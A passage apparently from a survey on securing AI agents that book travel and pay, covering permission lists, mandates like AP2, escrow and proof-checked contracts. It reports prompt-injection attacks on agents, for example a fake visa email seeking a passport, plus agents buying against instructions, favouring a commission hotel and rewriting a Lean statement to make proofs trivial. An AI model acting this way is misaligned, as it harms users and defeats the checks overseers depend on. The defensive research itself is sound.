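Progent uses a list of permitted tool calls instead of tracing influence. A language model writes the list from the user's request and specifies which details each call may contain. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the list. A solver, a program that can prove whether logical conditions conflict, then determines whether the new list would permit any call that the old one didn't. If so, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

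Suppose the family's assistant is allowed to email hotels in one town and then settles on one of them. Narrowing the permission to that hotel's address needs no approval. If a malicious page causes the model to add a stranger's address, the solver classifies the update as an expansion and the software holds it back. In the tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the rate of completed tasks about the same. It did so even though the test setup approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The first list alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. These results don't show whether Progent works better than FORGE, because attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded at different rates.

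Progent loses little utility because it allows any call on the list, even after the agent has read untrusted text. This also lets through attacks that use only listed calls. If the assistant may send any message to the chosen hotel, Progent won't block one that contains a passport number. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among valid options, which is how a dishonest hotel might win the family's booking.

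PACE, the newest of these systems, combines the two approaches. It traces which data may have influenced a call, and separately checks the call's effects against what the user's request authorised. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced utility by at most three percentage points. In a smaller test, attackers who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 attempts to make the agent exceed its authority, though so few attempts can't rule out a success rate of several per cent.

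Li and colleagues then removed parts of PACE to see which mattered. Most of the security came from checking effects against the request, not from tracing influence. The version they tested can release a call that tracing would have blocked, so it lacks the formal guarantee they proved for a stricter version. For the family, this suggests putting most of the effort into stating precisely what the assistant may do. Tracing is still useful for secrets such as passport scans, because a list of permitted recipients doesn't control what the assistant tells them. Some other recent systems track influence in similar detail. *From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey, describes one, Agent-Sentry, that checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

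### Handing work to another agent

An assistant might get around its limits by asking another agent to do what it can't. To prevent this, Tripathi and colleagues take their rule for budgets, which lets a handover only keep or tighten a limit, and apply it to everything else an agent may do. The second agent can use only tools that both agents are allowed to use, and it inherits every approval requirement.

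Suppose the family's assistant may search, book rooms and send email, and must ask before spending more than 500 euros. It hires a booking agent that may search, book rooms and rent cars, and must ask before making any non-refundable booking.

| | Family's assistant | Booking agent | Booking agent working for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Search, book rooms, send email | Search, book rooms, rent cars | Search, book rooms |
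| Approval required | Above 500 euros | Non-refundable bookings | Both cases |

The booking agent can't rent a car for the family, even though it may do so for other customers. PACE adds an expiry date and a limit on how many times agents can pass on the authority. It derives all these limits from the user's authenticated request, so nothing a model writes can extend them.

An approval shouldn't automatically carry over from one task to the next either. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with MALADE, a team of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. One of the agents may query a US government database of drug labels only after a supervisor approves it in the current session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 15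 answers were correct with and without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds. FORGE instructed the agent to keep asking until it received approval, so the test shows that the software can enforce the order of steps, but not that the supervisor would turn down a bad request.

A team of agents can also share one policy. Shi and colleagues applied Progent to a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They recommend separate policies when the agents belong to different users or need very different permissions.

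Information about risk also has to pass back to the agent that did the hiring. If the booking agent reads a malicious page and returns a summary, the family's assistant should treat the summary as tainted. Otherwise an agent could evade any rule about untrusted text by having another agent read it first. Kaptein and colleagues propose that a hired agent's result should at least carry the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data it used and any applicable barriers between departments. They leave open whether a violation by the hired agent should count against the agent that hired it.

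FORGE can follow influence between agents when it monitors all of them. But a hotel's agent runs on the hotel's computers, and the hotel doesn't have to share the agent's event graph. The family's software can't find out what that agent has read, so it should treat every reply as untrusted text, including one that says the room is now 640 euros and the family has agreed.

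## Controlling what an agent can pay for

The family can't inspect a hotel's agent, but the hotel relies on other companies to get paid. A card issuer, digital wallet or payment network can refuse a charge, whatever the two agents have told each other. To refuse the right charges, it has to know what the family wanted, which an ordinary card payment doesn't include. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

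Some newer systems use a mandate, a digitally signed record of what someone has authorised an agent to buy or pay. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

### A purchase with the family present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards. The alliance's payments working group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa.

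The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent is the family's assistant. The merchant is the hotel, and a payment processor collects payment for it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The family approves purchases on a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code so that the text the family approves doesn't pass through a language model. One company may fill several of these roles.

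Suppose the assistant has found a room for 590 euros and a parent is at the phone. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The assistant fills a cart, and the hotel signs a checkout that states the room and the price.
2. The assistant chooses a card from the family's wallet and drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the hotel's signed checkout. The Payment Mandate contains the hotel's name, the amount and the card.
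3. The trusted surface displays both mandates. The parent approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token, a code that stands in for the card in this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the mandate with the current cart and asks its processor to collect the money.
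6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The hotel and the processor then return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same digital fingerprint of the hotel's checkout. If the hotel raised the price to 640 euros after the parent approved 590, the fingerprint would no longer match and the purchase would fail. A thief couldn't use the Payment Mandate for a different purchase either.

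The wallet receives the amount, the payee, the card and the fingerprint, but no list of what the family is buying. This protects the family's privacy. It also means that only the hotel, which has an interest in making the sale, checks the items before payment.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a mandate to be signed in two ways. The trusted surface can sign with a credential that an outside issuer has given the family, or the company that provides the assistant can sign with its own key once the family has agreed. In the second case, the hotel and the wallet have to trust that the company asked the family. The company must keep this key out of the agent's reach, since an agent with the key could approve its own purchases.

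### A purchase while the family sleeps

To let the assistant book as soon as a price drops, even at night, the family has to approve limits in advance instead of a specific purchase. AP2 calls a mandate that sets limits "open" and a mandate for a specific purchase "closed". The open mandates include the assistant's public key so that no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the assistant finds a room, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones.

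| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted merchants and items | The family or the assistant's provider | The hotel |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The hotel's signed checkout and its fingerprint | The family or the provider if the family is present, otherwise the assistant | The hotel |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card, dates and repeated use | The family or the provider | The wallet, the card network and the hotel's processor |
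| Closed Payment Mandate | The payee, amount, card and fingerprint | The family or the provider if the family is present, otherwise the assistant | The wallet, the card network and the hotel's processor |

Suppose the open Payment Mandate allows one payment of up to 600 euros to any of three hotels. If the checkout lists the 590-euro room and a 25-euro cleaning fee, the wallet rejects the 615-euro payment. If the hotel collects the fee at the front desk, the mandate doesn't cover that fee. The assistant can also hide the parts of a mandate that a company doesn't need, so the hotel doesn't have to learn which other two hotels the family would accept.

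The standard limits can't express most of what the family cares about. An open Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items by their identifiers, so the family can't ask for "a quiet room for four near the station" unless someone turns that into a list of particular rooms. Developers may define new kinds of limit, but AP2 requires a company that doesn't recognise a limit to treat it as violated. The company can then ask the family to approve the final purchase, which is safe but may mean waking them up.

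The documentation is inconsistent about how to write spending limits. It defines the cap on a single payment as a whole number of cents, so 600 euros is 60000, but its example is 100.50. The example for a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars rather than cents. A developer who entered 60000 in the budget field to mean 600 euros might authorise 60,000 euros.

The total budget applies only to repeated payments under the same mandate, and whoever checks it has to keep a running total. Separate mandates for trains and hotels have separate totals, so the family has to divide its 2,000 euros between them, as it would between hired agents. AP2 also relies on the assistant's software, outside the model, to prevent it from using one open mandate for two overlapping purchases. Wallets and card networks may reject the second purchase, but the specification doesn't require them to.

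### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a particular text, but not that the assistant understood the family, chose well or avoided manipulation before drafting it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested the earlier version 0.1 of AP2, notes that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what the payment system executes but doesn't constrain how the agent reaches its decision.

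Existing records have the same gap. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions for users. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

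A shop that insisted on a mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the user never approved one. Mandates are still risky, because the user may approve one that is too broad. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. In one demonstration, the user wanted a camera for at most 50 dollars but approved a mandate that allowed 80 dollars and any payee. The mandate's signatures were still valid. The paper recommends that the trusted surface reject any maximum above the user's stated limit, instead of relying on the user to notice it.

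AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and classes every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits in the mandates to keep the damage small when an agent is fooled.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how well that works by having a simulated dishonest merchant try to manipulate the sample shopping agent that Google supplies with AP2 for purchases with the user present. On the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that the samples use by default, the merchant obtained another user's payment details in 90% of attempts, got the agent to assemble an altered cart in 56% and steered it to a more expensive product in 73.3%. Steering the agent to a more expensive product also worked at least sometimes on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Some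 of these comparisons rest on very few trials, so the differences between models are less certain than the main result.

The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked puts no limits in its mandates, because the user is supposed to check the cart. Google's sample for purchases made while the user is absent does include limits, so the researchers applied its two main limits to purchases that manipulated agents had already made.

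| What the manipulated agent did | Limit applied | Purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money to another payee | A list of permitted payees | 634 of 634 |
| Paid more than the displayed price | A cap at the requested price | 534 of 534 |
| Added an unwanted item without raising the total | A cap at the requested price | 0 of 597 |
| Chose a more expensive product | A tight cap | 567 of 567 |

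These are strong results for such simple rules. AP2's item list, which this test didn't include, should also catch many of the unwanted extras, since it rejects a checkout that contains anything not on the list. The more expensive products are harder to stop, because a cap blocks them only if it is tight.

For such cases, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request. Their rule flagged all 68 carts in which the agent had been steered to a more expensive product. It also flagged 16 of 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was right. It didn't flag the other eight because they stated a budget, which counts under the rule as permission to spend that much. Users who state a budget will therefore be interrupted less often, but may also get less warning about a poor choice within it.

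Louck and colleagues told Google about the leak of payment details, and Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. The fix depended on another change, and the leak still occurred in the sample software when they published in September 2026. Google was still reviewing their other findings.

### Eight checks before a payment

AP2 leaves it to the assistant's developer to decide which purchases to attempt. A spending policy on the family's side can stop some of them before any wallet or hotel is involved. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes one for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Before the software signs a payment, it asks eight questions in a fixed order:

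1. Is the amount within the limit for one payment?
2. Is it within the permitted hours?
3. Is the recipient on the permitted list?
4. Is the blockchain on the permitted list?
5. Is the type of transaction on the permitted list?
6. If the family wants to review the first payment, has the agent already made one under this policy?
7. Will enough money remain in the account?
8. Does the payment fit the daily, weekly and monthly budgets?

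The last check also reserves the money, so the software never reserves money for a payment that an earlier check would refuse. If the payment passes every check, it goes ahead. Otherwise the request goes to the family's phone, where it expires after 30 minutes by default. Wang acknowledges that an attacker could send so many requests that people start approving them without reading, and the design doesn't yet limit the number of requests.

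The family can have several policies at once, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. Suppose the family once allowed the assistant to pay up to 800 euros to anyone, and now adds a stricter policy of up to 600 euros to three named hotels without removing the old one. A payment of 750 euros to a fourth hotel fails the new policy but still goes through because it satisfies the old one. The stricter policy therefore restricts nothing until someone deletes the looser one. In Cedar, by contrast, a rule that forbids payments above 600 euros would override the old permission.

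Wang chose this behaviour so that people could combine limits, such as a separate one for each supplier. To reduce the risk, the software prompts for confirmation before it loosens a policy, and for a fingerprint or face scan before it raises a spending limit. But budgets in different currencies stay separate, so a limit of 600 in a euro-backed coin and another of 600 in a dollar-backed coin don't form a single cap.

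AESP also depends on complete mediation, so the assistant must have no other way to sign a payment. The family can freeze the assistant at any time, but that doesn't recall payments it has already signed. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or querying at most 5% of legitimate ones. The published design passes 208 software tests, which show that the code behaves as intended, but Wang leaves measuring those two rates to a later report.

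### Cards, tokens and payments between machines

A single-use card is a simpler way to limit an assistant. The issuer creates a card number for one purchase and sets a spending limit. Some issuers can also restrict the card to one merchant. The family could get a card for 600 euros that works only at the chosen hotel, and the issuer would decline a charge of 615. But the issuer doesn't learn which room or dates the assistant has booked. A tight limit can also cause the card to be declined at check-in, because many hotels place a temporary hold for possible damage on top of the room price.

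Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, the card networks' programmes for agents, rely on tokens, which are substitute card numbers like those phones use for contactless payments. An agent pays with the token, so it never needs the real card number, and the network can tie the token to that agent and refuse it elsewhere. Spending limits on the token work much like those on a single-use card.

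Card networks have a harder time telling whether the purchase matches the request. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has proposed a common way to send the consumer's intent along with a payment. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo invited comments on the framework until 30 September and might turn it into a specification. Until it does, card companies have no shared rule to enforce.

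Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2. The FIDO Alliance presents it as a way for users to authorise and control what agents do. Louck and colleagues classify it as a record that helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent a bad purchase. Such a record controls a payment only if a company checks it before the money moves.

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, handles purchases too small for card fees, such as one answer from a database. It uses stablecoins, digital coins that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. The protocol's name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid page, the seller's server replies with that code, a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server delivers the page once it has confirmed the payment.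 In the basic version, the signature fixes the amount, the recipient and a deadline, and the program that manages the coin rejects any payment that departs from them.

The coin's program can't check whether the page was worth the price, and it doesn't track the family's total budget, so the wallet has to do that with checks such as Wang's. Stablecoin payments have no built-in equivalent of a card refund claim, so the wallet's checks matter more than they would for a card. Developers can also add AP2's mandates, and Google publishes a sample that does so for payments made when the user isn't present.

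Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol serves a similar purpose. It also lets an agent set aside a sum for a seller at the start and draw on it in many small payments, which caps what that seller can collect. If the assistant sets aside 2 euros to look up hotels' extra fees, a faulty loop can waste at most 2 euros of the trip's budget.

| Means of payment | What the payment system can refuse | What it only records or never learns |
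|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | The wrong payee, amount, date or listed item, if the mandate contains those limits | Why the agent chose this room |
| Agent tokens from card networks | Use by another agent, or a charge above the token's limit | Whether the purchase matches the request |
| Verifiable Intent | Nothing by itself | What the user authorised |
| Single-use card | A second purchase, an excessive amount or, with some issuers, another merchant | The room, the dates and the cancellation terms |
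| x402 | A changed amount or recipient, or a late payment | The quality of the service and the family's total budget |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Anything beyond the sum set aside | Whether each small purchase was useful |

For the family's third night, a single-use card already gives most of the protection against overspending. AP2 mainly adds the list of acceptable rooms and signed evidence of what each side agreed to.

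### What merchants and banks can demand

Merchants and banks can also set conditions. Under AP2, a hotel that isn't sure it can meet an absent family's wishes may require someone to return and confirm the booking. The card issuer can challenge any payment, for instance with the confirmation screens banks already use for online purchases. The trusted surface then has to show the challenge to the family, so the assistant can't answer it.

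These protections apply only where both sides use them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common standard for online shopping, activates mandates only if the merchant and the platform both support them (*AP2 Mandates*). If the hotel doesn't, the assistant may use an ordinary payment form instead, which is another reason not to give the assistant the family's real card number.

A merchant may also want to limit what an agent can do in a customer's account. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes the Personal Agent Protocol, whose partners include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. An agent starts as a guest, which may be enough to ask about stock or returns. For the agent to do more, the customer signs in and chooses whether it may only read the account or also change it. The company decides which actions it accepts from agents. With read-only access, the family's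 assistant could look up a booking but not cancel it. Planned additions include finer limits on particular actions and a way to pay without sharing card details.

Others are working on how to identify agents. Ant International, the company behind the Alipay+ payment network, gives each agent a digital identity and a trust rating. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that Ant, Visa and Mastercard are developing a shared way to identify agents, while each network still makes its own payment decisions. Identification helps a bank block agents it doesn't recognise, but it wouldn't have prevented the shirt purchase, because a recognised agent made it from a real account.

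### How much people use these systems

Mandates appear to be little used in practice. As of August 2026, Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Google's sample agents use mock payment companies. Anthropic's commerce templates help shoppers fill a cart before payment, according to Biometric Update. This evidence doesn't rule out private trials, or agents that already buy things through ordinary websites.

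The companies' own figures mostly count partners. Ant reports that ten digital wallets, including Alipay and GCash, are adding its protocol for agent payments, and that seven merchant payment processors are taking part. Its wider network connects more than 50 payment partners. Ant also claims to have halved the steps needed to link an agent to a wallet. These figures are evidence that the industry is preparing, but they don't measure how many purchases agents make.

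AP2's documentation predicts that its mandates will become critical "in the near future", when people start to delegate purchases completely. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. The family's assistant may then need accounts with several protocols, and no payment company would have the total of its spending.

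## Enforcing a deal between parties who do not trust each other

Payment limits stop an agent from overspending, but they don't make anyone do the work. Suppose the family hires a travel agency's agent to book the whole trip and obtain a visa, for a fee of 300 euros. The agency built and runs the agent, so the family can't tell whether it favours hotels that pay the agency a commission. The agency can't tell whether the family will pay once it has the rooms. If the family pays first, the agency can do poor work or none, but if the agency works first, the family can refuse to pay.

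The agency could offer evidence about its agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way to run an agent and its safety filter on trusted hardware, which signs a statement that the filter ran before the agent responded. The family would know that a particular filter ran, but not whether the agent chose a good hotel, and the agency still couldn't be sure of getting its fee.

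### Escrow, bonds and someone to judge the work

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done, so neither side has to go first and trust the other to follow. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a version in which the client locks the fee before work starts, the agent submits evidence of what it did, and an evaluator checks the evidence. The money then goes to the agent or back to the client.

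Some agents already work this way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents that do business over a blockchain, describes the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow, which pays the agent after an evaluation, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. All jobs on the protocol settle through the same escrow program, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

Escrow puts only the fee at stake, but a careless agent can do far more than 300 euros' worth of damage. A bond, which is a deposit that the agent's side loses if it breaks the terms, puts more at stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the agent post a bond before it starts. The system then treats the work as acceptable unless the client objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found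 after the period ends doesn't cost the agent its bond, but it still lowers the agent's reputation score. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a lower score matters only if the agent can't return under a new name.

The right size for a bond depends on how often the panel catches cheating. Suppose the agency gains 80 euros by booking a worse hotel. If the panel would catch this half the time, the bond has to exceed 160 euros to make cheating unprofitable. If the panel would catch it one time in ten, the bond has to exceed 800 euros, which a small agency may not be able to set aside for every customer. The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it also prevents a family that can't spare the same amount from complaining.

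A smart contract can hold both the fee and the bond. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it pays out according to its code. *The Agent Economy* (2026) presents it as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In the paper's example, one agent hires another to perform a computation. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract verifies the proof and pays.

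This works well when software can check the whole result, so that nobody has to judge the quality of the work. For example, one marketplace pays bounties for mathematical theorems through smart contracts. It uses *SafeVerify*, a program that checks whether a submitted proof in the formal language Lean matches the required statement. The program also guards against tricks such as slipping in an extra assumption.

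A hotel booking is different because code on a blockchain can't verify the room. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a smart contract needs an "oracle", an outside source that assesses the work. They suggest an AI judge that reads the result and the terms and returns a pass or a fail. They would also let an independent AI overseer decide when an agent forfeits its bond. A judge with that power is an obvious target, and the agency could, for example, hide a prompt injection in the report it submits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

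For high-value deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period in advance. The parties could then contest or unwind a bad deal, though only as fast as people can act.

Refunds and forfeited bonds come after the harm. To prevent irreversible harm, such as a leaked passport scan, the parties need a check that runs before the action and that neither of them can switch off.

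### The travel contract

Proof-Carrying Contracts, published by Ciliberto and colleagues in October 2026, is designed to provide such a check. The two sides write their agreement in a language precise enough for a program to check, and sign it. The agency's agent then runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds what the contract protects, such as the fee and the passport. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both sides can use attestation to confirm which software it is running.

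The agent can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract, and each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that the call can't break the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can correct the proof or try something else.

The family's contract has these terms:

| Part of the contract | Terms |
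|---|---|
| Budget, at every moment | At most 2,000 euros in commitments, including fees |
| Hotels, at every moment | Only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Passport, at every moment | Disclosed only to the consulate |
| Fee | 300 euros in escrow, separate from the budget |
| Goal | Confirmed rooms for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Ending without success | A refund of the fee if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

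No formula can work out what rating a hotel deserves, so the parties appoint an expert, in this case an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Under the contract, its rating counts as the truth. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a 7 for a bad hotel.

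### What the agent has to prove

In the mathematics, a state describes everything relevant to the contract at one moment. For the trip, it includes the commitments, bookings, ratings, passport recipients, visa status and time. The constraint divides states into those that comply with the contract and those that breach it. The agent's view is the part of the state it can see, which in this contract is everything except the passport's contents.

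Each tool also has a model, which lists the states that might occur while the tool runs. It has to cover every response an outside service might return, and changes the tool doesn't cause, such as the passing of time. For the booking tool, the model might specify that commitments either stay the same or rise by the maximum charge in the request.

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock combines these pieces into a statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation. Write *v* for the agent's view, *i* for the details of the call, *C* for the constraint and *D* for the tool's model. The obligation is:

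*For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).*

In words, the agent considers every compliant state it can't rule out. From each one, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must comply with the contract. Outcomes include intermediate states, such as the moment when the hotel can charge the family but hasn't yet confirmed the room.

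The agent may not have all the facts, so it has to consider every state it can't rule out. Suppose that, under a different contract, the agent knew only that commitments were at most 1,500 euros. It could prove that a 400-euro booking was safe, because the total couldn't exceed 1,900. But even if the true commitments were only 900, it couldn't prove that a 600-euro booking was safe, because as far as it knew the total could reach 2,100.

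Requiring at least one outcome prevents the agent from getting approval for calls the model doesn't cover. The model lists no outcomes for such a call, so "every outcome complies" is true because no outcome fails to comply.

The facts may change while the agent is working on a proof. The Airlock therefore repeats a control step in which it reads the current state and then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The agent's request specifies the view it started from and how many control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof must allow for anything that could change during those steps. If it arrives too late, the call doesn't run.

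The control step also enforces limits that can be broken while the agent does nothing. Suppose a company lets an agent spend 100 euros on cloud computing, the running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The contract must keep 10 euros in reserve for the shutdown. If the control step checks every 3 minutes, it can safely wait for the next check only while the bill is at most 84 euros, because 3 more minutes of running and 5 of stopping could cost 16. If a program started stopping the jobs only when the bill reached 100 euros, the bill could reach 110, much as the agents that Ye and Tan tested overran their token budgets.

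### Two bookings and a payment

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the travel contract with a sample session in which the agency's agent isn't entirely honest. Before anything is booked, the agent requests a room at Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the obligation is false and has no valid proof, and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same rating.

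The agent then requests a room for the first night at Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates at 8, for up to 900 euros. Commitments will stay at zero if the booking fails and rise to 900 if it succeeds. Both totals are below 2,000, the rating is high enough and the passport hasn't been sent anywhere, so the agent can prove the obligation. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, telling it to send the passport to a certain address. The Airlock blocks the attempt because the address doesn't belong to the consulate. The Airlock only checks whether the agent has proved that each call complies, so it detects neither the prompt injection nor the conflict of interest.

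The tool that releases the fee also requires a proof that the agent has reached the goal. The agent first tries to collect while the visa is pending, and the Airlock blocks the payment. Once the rooms for all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent supplies the proof and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold a fee the agency has earned. If the consulate had refused the visa, or if waiting longer had risked missing the 30-day deadline, the control step would have closed the contract and refunded the family.

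### Why a proof can permit more than a policy

The approach goes back to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The stranger sends the program along with a proof that it follows the computer's published safety rules, and the computer checks the proof with a short program of its own. If someone tampers with either the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The computer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program. After one check, it can run the program many times, whereas the Airlock needs a new proof for every call because ratings, commitments and the visa's status change between calls.

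Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. A formal proof is a list of small steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker only has to confirm the steps. The agent has to find the proof, and it can use any model or a separate proving program to help, because the check doesn't depend on where the proof came from.

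A policy program, by contrast, must decide by itself whether to allow an action. Its author must find a rule that a program can apply and that is safe in every situation, and such rules often refuse safe actions too. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a cap of 600 euros per night keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would cost only 1,900.

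Linux has a similar problem. It lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system if a built-in analyser finds them safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into a space of 800 bytes. The second block starts where the first ends and can fill only the remaining space, so it can't go past byte 800. But the analyser tracks the second block's starting point and length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so the analyser concludes that the block might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step proof shows that the starting point and the maximum length always add up to 800. Researchers have extended Linux to check such proofs, so it can accept thousands of safe programs that the analyser alone rejects.

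Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a rule relies on the same view and tool models and never allows a call that might breach the contract, then every call it allows has a true obligation. An agent that can prove those obligations therefore has at least as much freedom as it would under any such rule.

For the family's trip, however, the proofs add little. A simple program could make the same decisions as the Airlock by adding each new charge to the existing commitments and looking up the hotel's rating and the passport's recipient. Proofs become more valuable when a clause requires reasoning that no fixed program can do in every case. Here, the family and the agency mainly gain a host that neither has to trust and a payment that neither can block or bring forward, and they could have both with a simple policy program inside the Airlock.

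### Seven assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold from its start to its close, whatever the agent requests and however dishonest it is. They also prove that a contract with a deadline begins either settlement or refund in time. These results depend on seven assumptions, none about the agent's honesty or skill.

| Assumption | An example of how it could fail |
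|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a forged proof through |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A booking triggers a fee that the model leaves out |
| The control step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant | It waits too long to close before the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes the price after the check |
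| The records remain true of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| The contract's terms are enough to protect the parties | No clause requires refundable rooms |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the family's card number |

The checker is a small part of the system, but a mistake in it can defeat all the other safeguards. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000-line checker for one of the Linux extensions. It sometimes accepted a step's conclusion without checking it, and the researchers showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the system. They wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only sound arguments. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean's own checker and suggest running several independent ones, so that a forged proof would have to pass all of them.

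An agent could also try to change the statement it has to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents altered the notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs so that the statement became trivial. The Airlock therefore has to build each obligation itself from the contract's agreed definitions.

The Airlock also depends on outside services. It reserves money for each payment in advance, and the reservations cover even charges that arrive after the contract closes, but only if the payment provider enforces the limit on each payment. If the provider lets merchants charge 5% over the limit, the 900-euro room could cost 945 euros, so the Airlock must reserve 945 from the start.

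Software can't force a hotel to honor a booking. An authentic confirmation shows that the booking service reported a reservation, but the hotel may still cancel it. The agent's proof that it met the goal therefore guarantees the family three rooms only if the hotels hold every confirmed reservation until its stated expiry.

Isolation allows the guarantee to cover every possible agent. If the agency's agent had another way to pay, the tool models would have to include any payment it might make during a call. The agent could then never prove that a booking was safe, because such a payment could break the budget at any time. Isolation also has to cover the company that runs the agent's language model, because it receives whatever the agent sends it. The family's itinerary and emails could leak this way, but the passport's contents can't because they never reach the agent.

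### A contract that holds but says the wrong thing

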